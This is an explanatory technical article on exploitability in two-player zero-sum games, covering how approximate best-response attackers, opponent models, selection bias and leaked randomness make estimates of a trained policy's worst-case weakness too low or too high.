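# How approximation error in a best-response search can make a trained policy look more robust than it is

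## What is exploitability, and why is it estimated with an imperfect opponent?

Exploitability measures how much more a strategy loses, on average, to the opponent best suited to beating it than perfect play would lose. Researchers in game theory and artificial intelligence use it to judge programs for poker, Go, chess and similar games, because a program that does well in ordinary play may still have a weakness that a determined opponent could find. A computer can calculate exploitability exactly in small games but not in large ones, where evaluators instead build the most damaging opponent they can and report how much it wins. If that opponent is poor, the program looks more robust than it is.

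### Games, policies and perfect play

The usual setting is a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, in which one player wins whatever the other loses. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. When players have hidden information, one situation can cover several states of the game. For example, a poker player who holds a queen cannot see whether the opponent holds a jack or a king, so the player has to use the same probabilities in both states. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to explain the information set, or decision point, which is a group of states that the player to move cannot tell apart. In chess and Go nothing is hidden, so each information set contains a single state.

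Write $u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ for the average payoff to player 1 when the players follow policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Player 2 then receives $u_2=-u_1$. A cautious player 1 would choose the policy whose worst result is as good as possible, and a cautious player 2 would do the same from the other side. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees meet:

$$v=\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

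The number $v$ is the game value, and "perfect play" below means a policy that guarantees it. Two such policies, one for each player, form a Nash equilibrium, a pair from which neither player can gain by switching alone. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) shows that the cautious policies and the equilibrium policies are the same in two-player zero-sum games but can differ with more players. This is one reason most work on exploitability considers two-player games. In rock-paper-scissors, the game value is 0, and perfect play chooses each action a third of the time.

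### From best response to exploitability

Take a target policy, meaning the fixed, trained policy under test, and let it play as player 1. An attacker is an opponent that an evaluator builds to beat it by legal play. The attacker with the highest average payoff is a best response. Exploitability is the amount by which a best response wins more against the target than it would win against perfect play:

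$$\varepsilon_1(\pi_1)=\max_{\pi_2}u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2)-(-v).$$

The subtracted term, $-v$, is player 2's payoff when both sides play perfectly. Exploitability is zero for a perfect policy and positive for any other policy.

Exploitability in rock-paper-scissors can be calculated by hand. In this example, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the target plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.25 and scissors with 0.25.

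| Attacker's action | Against rock (0.5) | Against paper (0.25) | Against scissors (0.25) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Paper | +0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Scissors | −0.5 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

Always playing paper is the best response, because mixing in other actions could only lower the average payoff. Since the game value is 0, the target's exploitability is 0.25.

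Most games treat the two seats differently. In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes, Bowling and colleagues proved that perfect play wins the dealer between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.) A policy that loses 100 thousandths per hand from the other seat, against its best response, is therefore only about 11 worse than perfect. For most large games nobody knows $v$. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, avoid the difficulty by having the players swap seats, so that the value of the pair of games is zero:

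$$\varepsilon(\pi)=\tfrac12\Big[\max_{\pi_2'}u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2')+\max_{\pi_1'}u_1(\pi_1',\pi_2)\Big].$$

Here $\pi=(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ holds the target's policy for each seat, and the unknown $v$ has dropped out.

Many papers report a related quantity, NashConv. It adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi)=\sum_{i}\Big[\max_{\pi_i'}u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi)\Big],$$

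where $\pi_{-i}$ is the policy of the player other than $i$. In a zero-sum game the two subtracted terms cancel, because $u_1(\pi)+u_2(\pi)=0$. What remains is the bracket in the previous formula, so exploitability is half of NashConv, which is also the convention in *RSD-Poker* (2026). If the rock-paper-scissors target sits in both seats, NashConv is 0.5 and exploitability 0.25. The factor of two is a common trap when comparing figures across papers.

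Poker results are given in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h). For scale, a player who folds every hand loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, an average of 750 mbb/h. (The same player's NashConv is 1500.) Bowling and colleagues cite 50 mbb/h as a common benchmark for what a professional hopes to win from a weaker opponent.

### Why win rates do not measure the worst case

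Exploitability is a maximum over every legal policy. Letting programs play each other and counting the winnings is much easier than finding that maximum, but it gives only an average over the opponents that took part. The rock-heavy target above breaks even against players who always choose rock and wins 0.25 per game from players who always choose scissors, so a tournament made up of such players would never show its weakness to paper.

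Poker programs can be highly exploitable without their tournament results showing it. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, every match among the top three programs had a margin of less than 24 mbb/h. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) attacked the second- and third-placed programs and two older entrants. Each of the four was exploitable for more than 3180 mbb/h, over four times what it would have lost by folding every hand.

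Even a nearly perfect opponent can fail to expose a weakness. Bowling and colleagues matched older limit hold'em programs against Cepheus, their own program, whose exploitability is just under 1 mbb/h. The 2008 version of Hyperborean lost 22.5 mbb/h and the 2009 version lost 18.9, with overlapping margins of error. By those scores, the newer version looks as good as the older one or slightly better, but exact calculation put its exploitability at 441 mbb/h, against 267 for the older one. Cepheus is designed to limit its own losses against any opponent, which doesn't require steering play towards a particular opponent's mistakes.

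Head-to-head results can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes such matches an unsatisfactory measure of relative strength, especially because research groups have not agreed on a common set of opponents.

Exploitability is not a complete measure of skill. Schmid points out that a strong chess program with one losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. Rudolph and colleagues observe that in complex games, policies with low exploitability tend to win reliably, even if their exploitability is not zero. Still, exploitability and win rates measure different things, and an evaluator who cares about robustness needs exploitability because it measures the worst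 case.

### Finding the best response

Finding a best response is easier than finding perfect play because the target's probabilities stay fixed. The attacker can treat the target's moves as chance events, like the shuffle of a deck. This reduces the two-player game to the single-agent problem of choosing actions that maximise average reward in a fixed, random environment. An optimal solution to that problem is exactly a best response, and standard reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, applies directly. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) builds on this reduction. The reduction assumes that the target carries nothing over from one game to the next, whereas Schmid analyses a program that adapts to its past opponents as a repeated game.

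The best response can also be computed exactly. Johanson and colleagues describe the conventional method, which walks the full game tree. On the way down, the program tracks how likely the target is to reach each point with each possible hand. At the end of each line of play, it weights the payoffs by those probabilities. On the way back up, it takes the highest-valued action where the attacker chooses and adds up the branches where the target or chance does. The weights matter because the attacker cannot see the target's cards and so must choose one action for a whole information set. The value at the root is what the best response wins.

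An exact best response can be computed in one pass through the game tree, but in large games that pass takes too long. Limit hold'em is the smallest poker game that people play competitively, and Johanson and colleagues estimated that visiting each of its states once would take ten years at three billion states per second. They found shortcuts that made the exact calculation feasible for that game, but other games are far larger. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) counts about $3.2\times10^{14}$ decision points in limit hold'em and $6.4\times10^{161}$ in the no-limit version played at the competition, where a player may bet any whole number of dollars up to a stack of 20,000. Treating hands that differ only by an interchange of suits as one reduces the second figure to about $2.8\times10^{160}$, which is usually rounded to $10^{160}$. Go is even larger. *Combinatorics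 of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) computes the exact number of legal positions on the standard board, which is roughly $2.1\times10^{170}$ according to the ChessProgramming wiki's entry *John Tromp*. No plausible improvement in hardware would make a full pass through a tree of this size possible.

Researchers therefore usually compute exploitability exactly for small games and estimate it for larger ones. *NashPG* (2025) is typical. It computes exact exploitability for two miniature poker games, and for larger games it trains a new attacker against the frozen target at each checkpoint. An attacker produced by training or by an inexact search is an approximate best response.

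### Tree search and its networks

Many of the attackers and targets in this literature choose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores only a small, promising part of the game tree. The program runs many simulations from the current position. In each one it walks down the part of the tree built so far until it reaches a position not yet in the tree, adds that position, estimates its value, and passes the estimate back up to update the averages along the path. On the way down, a common rule is to pick the action $a$ with the highest score

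$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average result of $a$ so far, $P(a)$ a prior guess at how good it is, $n(a)$ the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ the total number of tries at that position, and $c$ a constant. The second term favours actions that look promising and have had few tries. After the last simulation the program chooses its move from the visit counts. The number of simulations per move is the search budget; Timbers and colleagues gave their Go targets 800. When an attacker searches this way, it also needs to know what the target would do at the target's turns. It can query the target itself or use a stand-in, called an opponent model. With hidden cards there is one more step. The attacker built by Timbers and colleagues, ISMCTS-BR, begins each simulation by drawing the target's cards from the probabilities that the target's own play implies.

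The prior guess $P(a)$ comes from a policy network, a neural network that takes a position and returns a probability for each action. After each search, training moves these probabilities towards the share of visits each action received, so that the next search starts with better guesses. A policy network can also play without search, but it is then a different policy from the full program. Evaluators of a Go program normally test the network and search together.

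A value network supplies the estimate at the end of each simulation. It takes a position and predicts the final result, which spares the search from playing the game out. The idea is old: Alan Turing's chess algorithm of 1950 looked two moves ahead. In ISMCTS-BR one network has both outputs, and training minimises

$$(z-\hat z)^2-\sum_a q(a)\log p(a)+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term compares the predicted result $\hat z$ with the actual result $z$, the second compares the network's probabilities $p$ with the visit shares $q$, and the third keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. An attacker's value network has to predict the result against this particular target, and a position that is lost against perfect play may be winning if the target is about to blunder. An attacker whose value network has not learned this will avoid the positions it should be looking for.

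Every part of this machinery can be wrong: the opponent model, the depth of the search, the priors, the value estimates. An error in any of them can leave the attacker with a worse policy than the best response, and a worse policy wins less. So, provided that the attacker plays legally and its average score rests on enough games, the score is a lower bound on exploitability. The shortfall is the exploitability gap:

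$$\text{true exploitability}=\text{exploitability revealed by the attacker}+\text{exploitability gap}.$$

The evaluator observes only the first term on the right. If the search for an attacker in rock-paper-scissors had tried rock and scissors but never paper, its best score would have been 0, the same as against a perfect target, and the gap would have been the full 0.25. Evaluators report the weakness that one attacker found, and readers routinely mistake it for the target's total weakness.

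## When is the estimate a true lower bound, and when can it be too high?

An attacker's score is provably a lower bound on exploitability only under certain conditions, which an evaluator can break without noticing. The reported exploitability can then be higher than the true value.

### Why the error has one sign

Let $\pi_1$ be the target policy, $\Pi_2$ the set of all legal policies for the other seat, and $\hat\pi_2$ the attacker that the evaluator built. Since $\hat\pi_2$ belongs to $\Pi_2$, it cannot win more than the best member of that set:

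$$u_2(\pi_1,\hat\pi_2)\;\le\;\max_{\pi_2\in\Pi_2}u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

Adding the game value $v$ to both sides gives the exploitability that the attacker reveals on the left and the target's exploitability on the right. The two sides are equal only if the attacker is a best response. The average payoff over a fixed number of real games has expected value $u_2(\pi_1,\hat\pi_2)$, so it obeys the same inequality in expectation.

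The attacker's expected score is a lower bound no matter how it chooses its moves. Lisý and Bowling make this point about local best response (LBR), their poker attacker that looks one action ahead and assumes checks and calls afterwards. LBR plays legal poker, so on average it cannot win more than the worst-case opponent, and a longer look-ahead would not change that. The attacker can even keep learning during the scored games, because it starts each game with some legal policy. The argument also holds with more than two players, as long as everyone except the attacker stays fixed. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trains an attacker against two frozen copies of a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The attacker won about 1 unit per round against an early version of the program and about 0.25 against later ones, and the paper treats these scores as lower bounds.

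An evaluator with several lower bounds can keep the largest. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained attackers against DORA, their program that beats top human players at a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy. An attacker trained with a standard reinforcement learning method won 77.0% of its games, and one trained with an adaptation of DORA's own method won 90.5%. Both figures are valid lower bounds on the best attacker's win rate, but 77.0% alone would make DORA look much more robust than it is.

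The bound also requires the correction for seats. Without it, an evaluator who attacked a perfect limit hold'em policy only from the dealer's seat could record a sizable profit, even though the policy's exploitability is zero.

### Four sources of the gap

The exploitability gap has four sources: a restricted set of actions or attackers, a wrong opponent model, a search that is not optimal even against its own model, and unfinished training.

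To separate them, write $U(\sigma)$ for the average payoff of an attacker $\sigma$ against the real target. Let $R$ be the set of attackers that the method could produce at all, for instance those that use only a few bet sizes. Let $\sigma^{m}$ be the member of $R$ that does best against the opponent model, $\sigma^{s}$ the attacker that the search would produce with fully trained networks, and $\hat\sigma$ the attacker that the evaluator actually has. Then

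$$\text{gap}=\underbrace{\max_{\Pi_2}U-\max_{R}U}_{\text{restriction}}+\underbrace{\max_{R}U-U(\sigma^{m})}_{\text{opponent model}}+\underbrace{U(\sigma^{m})-U(\sigma^{s})}_{\text{search}}+\underbrace{U(\sigma^{s})-U(\hat\sigma)}_{\text{training}}.$$

The intermediate terms cancel, which leaves the best response's payoff minus the attacker's.

Lisý and Bowling's test on a player who always calls shows two of these sources. The best response waits until all the cards are out and then bets everything if it is more likely than not to win, which earns about 50 big blinds per hand. When LBR could only fold or call, it won nothing, so the restriction hid the whole weakness. With a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet added, it won 34. Most of the 16-blind shortfall came from the search, because LBR bet everything as soon as it was ahead and could not take the money back if later cards went against it.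 Forcing LBR to call through the first two betting rounds raised its winnings to 49. This further restriction did no harm against this opponent, and it stopped LBR from betting too early.

As that result suggests, the sources can offset each other. The restriction and opponent-model terms are never negative, but the search and training terms can be. Suppose an attacker's model of the rock-heavy target from the earlier example (rock 0.5, paper 0.25, scissors 0.25) wrongly puts rock at 0.3, paper at 0.5 and scissors at 0.2. A perfect search against this model chooses scissors, which loses 0.25 per game to the real target, while a search that picks actions at random breaks even. Here a better search would make the estimate worse. The total gap still cannot be negative while the conditions of the proof hold.

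For the estimate to be a true lower bound, the attacker has to play the real game against the real target policy, without access to hidden cards or the target's random numbers. The target also has to stay fixed, and the final score has to come from games that were not used to choose the attacker.

### Keeping score inside a model

The estimate remains a lower bound when the attacker plans against a model of the target. *Approximate Exploitability* notes that replacing the target with a model during the search weakens the attacker but still yields a valid approximate best response. The estimate can be too high if the evaluator also uses the model to score the attacker.

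Suppose an evaluator watches the rock-heavy target for a single game and assumes it always plays the action it played in that game. The attacker picks whatever beats that action, so its predicted score is 1 per game, four times the true exploitability of 0.25. In real play, the attacker would use paper half the time and scissors or rock a quarter of the time each, depending on which action the evaluator saw, and would average only 0.0625 per game. The same modelling error therefore makes the estimate too high when the attacker is scored against the model, and too low when it is scored in real games.

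More data shrinks the overestimate but doesn't remove it. If the model consists of observed frequencies, the estimated payoff of each action is right on average, but the attacker picks the action with the highest estimate, which is often too high by chance. In a one-move game like this, the predicted score is on average at least as high as the true exploitability, however many games the evaluator has watched.

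In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) used a million observed games of limit hold'em to model a program similar to Orange, an overly aggressive poker player. They then built a series of attackers that relied on the model more and more heavily. The attackers kept improving against the model, but they started to do markedly worse against the program itself once their reliance on the model passed a certain point. An evaluator who looked only at scores against the model would have picked the wrong attacker and overstated what it could win.

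Testing the attacker in a second model fitted to separate data can still leave the estimate too high. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) studies policies that choose treatments from historical data, and finds that evaluation inside a predictive model can stay biased even when the models used for choosing and for scoring come from separate samples. Separate data addresses random noise but not an error that both models share, such as one from using the same default action wherever they have no observations.

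A learned model of the game's rules carries the same risk as a model of the opponent. In *NashDreamer*, by Holeček and Lisý (2026), a program learns a model of how a game works and trains its policy partly on games simulated in that model. In Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck, one version of the model mistakenly dealt both players the same card. An attacker scored in such a model could collect winnings from deals that cannot occur. For games small enough to solve, Holeček and Lisý therefore compute NashConv in the true game. They query the trained policy at every information set, apply the true list of legal actions, and work through the full tree with the true deal probabilities.

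In large games, researchers use a substitute for the program being tested mostly because it runs faster. Diplomacy programs that search can take several seconds per move, so earlier researchers trained a fast network to imitate such a program and then trained their attacker against the imitation. The attacker's score is a lower bound on the imitation's exploitability, which may be higher or lower than the original's. Bakhtin and colleagues instead made their training loop fast enough to attack the searching program directly.

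### Hidden cards and random seeds

An attacker may know the target's entire policy, because exploitability is defined as a maximum over attackers against that fixed policy. But it may not know the hidden outcomes of the target's random choices or of the deal. In poker, the attacker is allowed to infer the probability of each of the target's possible hands from the target's betting, as LBR does. If it saw the actual hand, it could act differently in states that the rules require it to treat alike. Its policy would then lie outside $\Pi_2$, and the proof would no longer apply.

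In rock-paper-scissors, an attacker that sees the target's move before choosing its own wins every game. It scores 1 against the rock-heavy target and also against perfect play, whose exploitability is 0, so its score does not measure exploitability at all.

Such a leak can happen by accident when the target's probabilities come from a randomised procedure. Some poker programs, for example, play a simplified version of the game and use random sampling to translate real bets into it, so the probabilities differ from one query to the next. If the attacker reads the output of the same query that the target then acts on, it learns part of the outcome. To prevent this, Lisý and Bowling average many samples of the policy for the attacker and draw a new, independent sample for the target's move. Bakhtin and colleagues similarly give the attacker an average of three runs of the target's search, while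 the target plays from a fourth run that the attacker never sees.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the effect of using separate runs. Suppose each run of the target's search returns a single action, which is rock in half of the runs and paper or scissors in a quarter each. An attacker that reads the same run the target plays from scores 1, which is above the true value of 0.25. An attacker that reads three other runs, plays the best reply to their average and breaks ties at random scores about 0.08. This estimate is below the true value because the three runs give only a rough model of the target.

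The evaluator may use hidden information that the attacker cannot see. Lisý and Bowling score each line of play against every hand the target could have held, not only the one it was dealt. Combined with replaying the same deals with the seats swapped, this narrowed their margins of error by roughly 20%. Using the hidden information for scoring doesn't change the expected score, because the attacker makes its decisions without it.

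### A target that changes between games

*Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) uses a small game to show why the target has to stay fixed. Player 1 secretly chooses heads or tails. A public coin flip then puts player 2 in one of two situations, where it also chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. Player 2 plays perfectly whenever its probability of heads, averaged over the two situations, is one half.

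Now suppose player 2 is a program with memory. It plays heads in whichever situation it meets first and tails in the other, and repeats those choices forever. An evaluator who queries the program in both situations and records the answers gets a table with heads in one and tails in the other, which is a perfect policy with an exploitability of 0. But the program always plays heads in its first game, so an attacker who plays heads is certain to win that game.

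That win is far too high as an estimate of the table's exploitability, but it describes the program accurately, and the table is misleading. The bound has a clear meaning again if the evaluator resets the target's memory before every game. This program then becomes a fixed policy that always plays heads, with an exploitability of 1. If the target will keep its memory in use, the evaluator has to play whole series of games and measure the average loss over a series.

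A program can cause the same confusion by running a new search in each situation. Šustr and colleagues examined online outcome sampling, a search method that concentrates on the situation the player has reached. In their experiment, the full policy from each search had an exploitability of only about 0.001. But the searches approached different perfect policies, and the program plays a part of each, so the combined policy still had an exploitability of 0.17 after a million iterations. For example, suppose one perfect policy plays heads in the first situation and tails in the second, and another mixes evenly in both. A program that follows the former in the first situation and the latter in the second plays heads 75% of the time, and loses 0.5 per game to an opponent who always plays heads. An evaluator therefore has to attack the moves the program makes in play, not the policy from any one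 search.

### Picking the best of many attackers

Training is partly random, so evaluators often train several attackers and report the score of the best one. If they use the same games to choose that attacker and to measure its score, the score tends to be too high, because the choice favours attackers that got lucky in those games.

Suppose twenty attackers all play rock against the rock-heavy target. Rock wins a quarter of the games, loses a quarter and draws the rest, so each attacker is worth exactly 0. The variance is 0.5 per game, and the standard deviation of an attacker's average over 100 games is $\sqrt{0.5/100}\approx0.071$. The highest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best attacker will therefore show about

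$$1.87\times0.071\approx0.13$$

per game, although none of the twenty can win anything in the long run.

In this case the inflated figure still lies below the target's exploitability of 0.25. The bound fails when the attackers are good, or when there is little to find:

| Twenty attackers, 100 games each | True value of each | Average score of the best | Target's exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
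| Rock against the rock-heavy target | 0 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Paper against the rock-heavy target | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Any action against perfect play | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest case, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, but the highest estimate averages 0.85. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) describes the same bias in machine learning when researchers train several models and report the best result on a shared dataset.

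The problem is worse in poker because luck strongly affects each hand. Johanson and Bowling put the standard deviation in limit hold'em at about 6,000 thousandths of a bet per hand. Twenty worthless attackers that play 10,000 hands each would therefore produce a best score of about 112 thousandths of a bet per hand, more than twice what a strong player hopes to win. This inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of hands, so halving it takes four times as many hands.

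Choosing the attacker on one set of games and scoring it on another fixes this problem. The new games give an unbiased estimate of what the chosen attacker wins, so the original proof applies again. The best of the twenty rock players would average 0 in its second hundred games. *Approximate Exploitability* usually avoids the choice by reporting the average over the last five versions of the attacker's network. An average of true lower bounds is a true lower bound, though it is looser than the bound from the best of the five.

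Playing a very large number of games can also make the inflation too small to matter. For games too large to solve, Holeček and Lisý train ten attackers for each seat, play 100,000 games with each, and add the highest scores from the two seats. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, luck adds less than 0.01 to that total on average. For their best policy in a 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, the highest scores gave a NashConv of 0.168 and the average scores gave 0.093. Luck explains little of that difference, so some attackers must have been better than others, and taking the maximum was the right choice.

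Choosing when to stop based on the results can make the estimate too high, just as choosing a winner can. An evaluator might send one rock player against the rock-heavy target, stop after the first game if the rock player wins, and otherwise play a second game and average the two. The expected result is 0.125, although the attacker's true value is 0. Fixing the number of games in advance prevents this.

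Even then, the bound holds only on average, and a single score can land above the true exploitability by chance. For an attacker that is already a best response, this happens about half the time. The lower bound to report is therefore the bottom of a confidence interval. For example, subtracting 1.64 standard errors from the score gives a number that exceeds the attacker's true value only about 5% of the time. For one paper player after 100 games against the rock-heavy target, this subtracts about 0.14, so a score of 0.25 would typically give a lower bound of only 0.11. After 10,000 games, the amount subtracted is less than 0.014.

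## What goes wrong when the attacker plans against a learned copy of the policy?

To plan, an attacker has to predict how the target policy will reply and, in games with hidden cards, which cards it is likely to hold. If these predictions come from a learned copy, the attacker finds the best strategy against the copy, which may work poorly against the target. The attacker's expected score against the target is still a lower bound on exploitability, but it can be zero or negative even when the target is weak.

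### Where ISMCTS-BR uses the target policy

ISMCTS-BR, the attacker from *Approximate Exploitability*, chooses each move by a tree search from its current information set. Each simulation has four steps:

1. **Draw the hidden information.** The program samples a complete history of the game, including the target's cards. It gives each history the probability that follows from the target's policy and from everything the attacker has seen.
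2. **Play forward.** At the attacker's turns, the program picks the action with the highest search score. At the target's turns, it asks the target policy for a reply, given the cards drawn in step 1.
3. **Estimate the result.** If the simulation leaves the tree before the game ends, the value network supplies an estimate. Otherwise the program uses the actual payoff.
4. **Back up the result.** The program updates its averages and visit counts, keeping one set of statistics per information set.

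Once the real game is over, its result and the visit shares become training data for the network.

Step 1 uses Bayes' rule. Let $s$ be the attacker's information set, $c(h)$ the probability of the deals in history $h$, and $\pi(h)$ the product of the target's probabilities for the actions it took along $h$. Then

$$\Pr(h\mid s)=\frac{c(h)\,\pi(h)}{\sum_{h'\in s}c(h')\,\pi(h')}.$$

The attacker's own action probabilities cancel because it acts the same way in all histories it cannot tell apart. An older form of this search, which did not draw the hidden cards from this distribution, could beat simple opponents. However, *Approximate Exploitability* notes that it does not converge to a best response no matter how many simulations it runs.

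The target's policy is therefore used in three places: the probabilities in step 1, the replies in step 2, and the training games whose results the value network learns from. An evaluator can substitute a copy in any of them. A copy in step 1 gives the attacker wrong beliefs about the hidden cards, and a copy in step 2 gives it wrong replies to plan against. A copy in the training games trains the value network on results against the copy rather than the target.

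Playing the training games against the real target limits the errors caused by planning against a copy. *Approximate Exploitability* did this in Go, where the attacker's search predicted replies using only the target's policy network, but the games were against the full program. The attacker's value network could then learn which positions win against the real target. But the search uses the value network's estimates only where a simulation leaves the tree, so as the search budget grows and the tree gets deeper, more of the copy's replies lie between the current move and the estimate.

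Timbers and colleagues let the evaluator choose whichever substitute suits the circumstances, because the score remains a lower bound with any of them. This does not establish how loose the bound becomes.

### Why evaluators use a copy

The attacker uses a learned copy mainly for speed, as in the Diplomacy work, because step 2 may query the target many times in a single simulation. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that exactly simulating a target that runs its own search multiplies the compute needed to train and run the attacker by the target's search budget. In one of their tests, however, the extra accuracy of exact simulation raised the attacker's win rate from 15% to 88%.

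Some programs return only an action, not its probability. *Approximate Exploitability* suggests either training a copy on the observed actions or querying the program repeatedly in the same state and counting the actions it returns. Counting is unreliable for rare actions, and a strong program's blunders are often rare. An action with a probability of 1% has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 queries.

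Step 1 needs even more queries than step 2, because it requires the target's probabilities for every hand the target might hold, at every decision the target has made so far. In Texas hold'em, an attacker who has seen only its own two cards has to consider 1,225 opposing hands. In games with much more hidden information, a program cannot list every possibility. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the exact calculation with a neural network that learns to generate plausible hidden states.

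### Wrong replies

Suppose a copy of the rock-heavy target (rock 0.5, paper 0.25, scissors 0.25) gives these actions probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

| Attacker's action | Payoff against the copy | Payoff against the target |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.1 | 0 |
| Paper | −0.1 | 0.25 |
| Scissors | 0 | −0.25 |

A perfect search against the copy chooses rock, which has a predicted payoff of 0.1 but a real payoff of 0. Paper is the best action against the target and would have won 0.25, but it is the worst action against the copy.

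A small increase in the copy's error can make the loss jump. Paper remains the best choice against any copy that plays rock more than a third of the time and scissors less than a third of the time. A copy that plays scissors 33% of the time and rock 42% of the time is therefore as good as the real policy for finding the weakness. If the copy instead plays scissors 34% of the time and rock 41%, the attacker switches to rock and the gap jumps from 0 to 0.25. The copy only has to rank the actions correctly, but an evaluator who doesn't already know the best action cannot tell how much accuracy that takes.

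An experiment with the board game Connect4 is consistent with this. *BRExIt* (Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers, 2022) trained players against fixed opponents for 48 hours each. Some players searched with the opponent's true policy, and others with a copy learned during training. A run that used the true policy had a 77% chance of ending with a higher win rate than a run that used the copy. The copy, in turn, had about a 90% chance of ending with a higher win rate than the usual self-play assumption that the opponent plays like oneself.

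Hernandez and colleagues also compared copies trained on the opponent's full action probabilities with copies trained only on the actions it took. Training on the full probabilities gave more accurate predictions, but players that searched with those copies did not win detectably more. The researchers suggest that extra accuracy may stop helping beyond some point. But each comparison used only six runs per side, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

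### Wrong beliefs

In a poker example, the target is dealt strong and weak hands equally often, and bets 90% of the strong hands and 10% of the weak ones. The copy bets half of each. The attacker holds a medium hand that beats every weak hand and loses to every strong one. The pot is 1, the target bets 1, and the attacker can fold for 0 or call. A successful call wins 2 (the pot and the bet), and a failed one loses 1.

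Under the copy, a bet carries no information, so strong and weak hands remain equally likely and calling is worth

$$0.5\times 2-0.5\times 1=+0.5.$$

In reality, 90% of the bets come from strong hands, and calling is worth

$$0.1\times 2-0.9\times 1=-0.7.$$

The attacker calls and loses 0.7 every time the target bets. No search budget can correct this, because every simulation starts from the wrong mixture of hands.

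The target and the copy both bet 50% of their hands, so comparing their overall betting frequencies would not reveal the copy's error. The error appears only when the comparison separates strong hands from weak ones.

The error also compounds if the target bets again by the same rule. Strong hands are then 81 times as likely as weak ones, but the copy still implies even odds. The failure is more extreme when the target takes an action that the copy gives zero probability with every possible hand. The denominator in Bayes' rule is then zero, so the program has to fall back on some arbitrary belief.

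An evaluator can avoid this kind of error by querying the target with any hand, which takes more computing time, but often can't avoid it with only records of games. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) explains that counting actions is enough to model a fixed opponent when nothing is hidden. When cards are private, the observer may not know which decision point the opponent was at, and so can't count actions separately for each one. The paper shows that existing methods fail to model even fixed opponents accurately in small two-player games.

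Li, Lanctot and colleagues measured how wrong beliefs affect search in Deal or No Deal, a bargaining game in which two players divide a pool of items and neither knows how much the other values each item. They ran the same search with different ways of drawing the other player's values. Drawing from the exact probabilities worked about as well as giving the search the true values. Always drawing the first or last legal entry in a database did worst, and drawing uniformly at random fell in between. The learned network performed about as well as uniform drawing at first and came close to the exact method as data accumulated.

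Deal or No Deal is not zero-sum, so these rewards do not measure exploitability. But the experiment shows that belief error alone can weaken a search, and that a network can learn good beliefs if it is trained on the attacker's own games.

### How much a small error can cost

If the copy is close to the target everywhere, we can bound the gap. The usual measure of closeness is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For the rock-paper-scissors copy it is $(0.2+0.05+0.15)/2=0.2$. Total variation distance is also the lowest rate at which an action drawn from the target and one drawn from the copy can differ, across all ways of pairing the draws.

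Suppose the attacker uses the copy throughout, and that:

- the copy is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the target at every decision the target could reach, with every hand it could hold;
- the target makes at most $T$ decisions per game;
- the highest and lowest payoffs differ by $R$;
- the attacker $\hat\sigma$ scores within $\delta$ of the best possible result against the copy.

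Write $U(\sigma)$ for the average payoff of an attacker $\sigma$ against the target and $\hat U(\sigma)$ for its payoff against the copy. Imagine playing two games side by side, one against each, with the same deals and the same random choices by the attacker. At each of the target's decisions, the favourable pairing makes the two actions agree with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The games therefore stay identical to the end with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. If they separate, the payoffs differ by at most $R$. So for every attacker,

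$$|U(\sigma)-\hat U(\sigma)|\le B,\qquad B=R\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\big).$$

Let $\sigma^*$ be a best response to the real target. Applying this inequality twice gives

$$U(\sigma^*)\le \hat U(\sigma^*)+B\le \hat U(\hat\sigma)+\delta+B\le U(\hat\sigma)+\delta+2B,$$

and therefore

$$\text{gap}\le \delta+2R\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\big).$$

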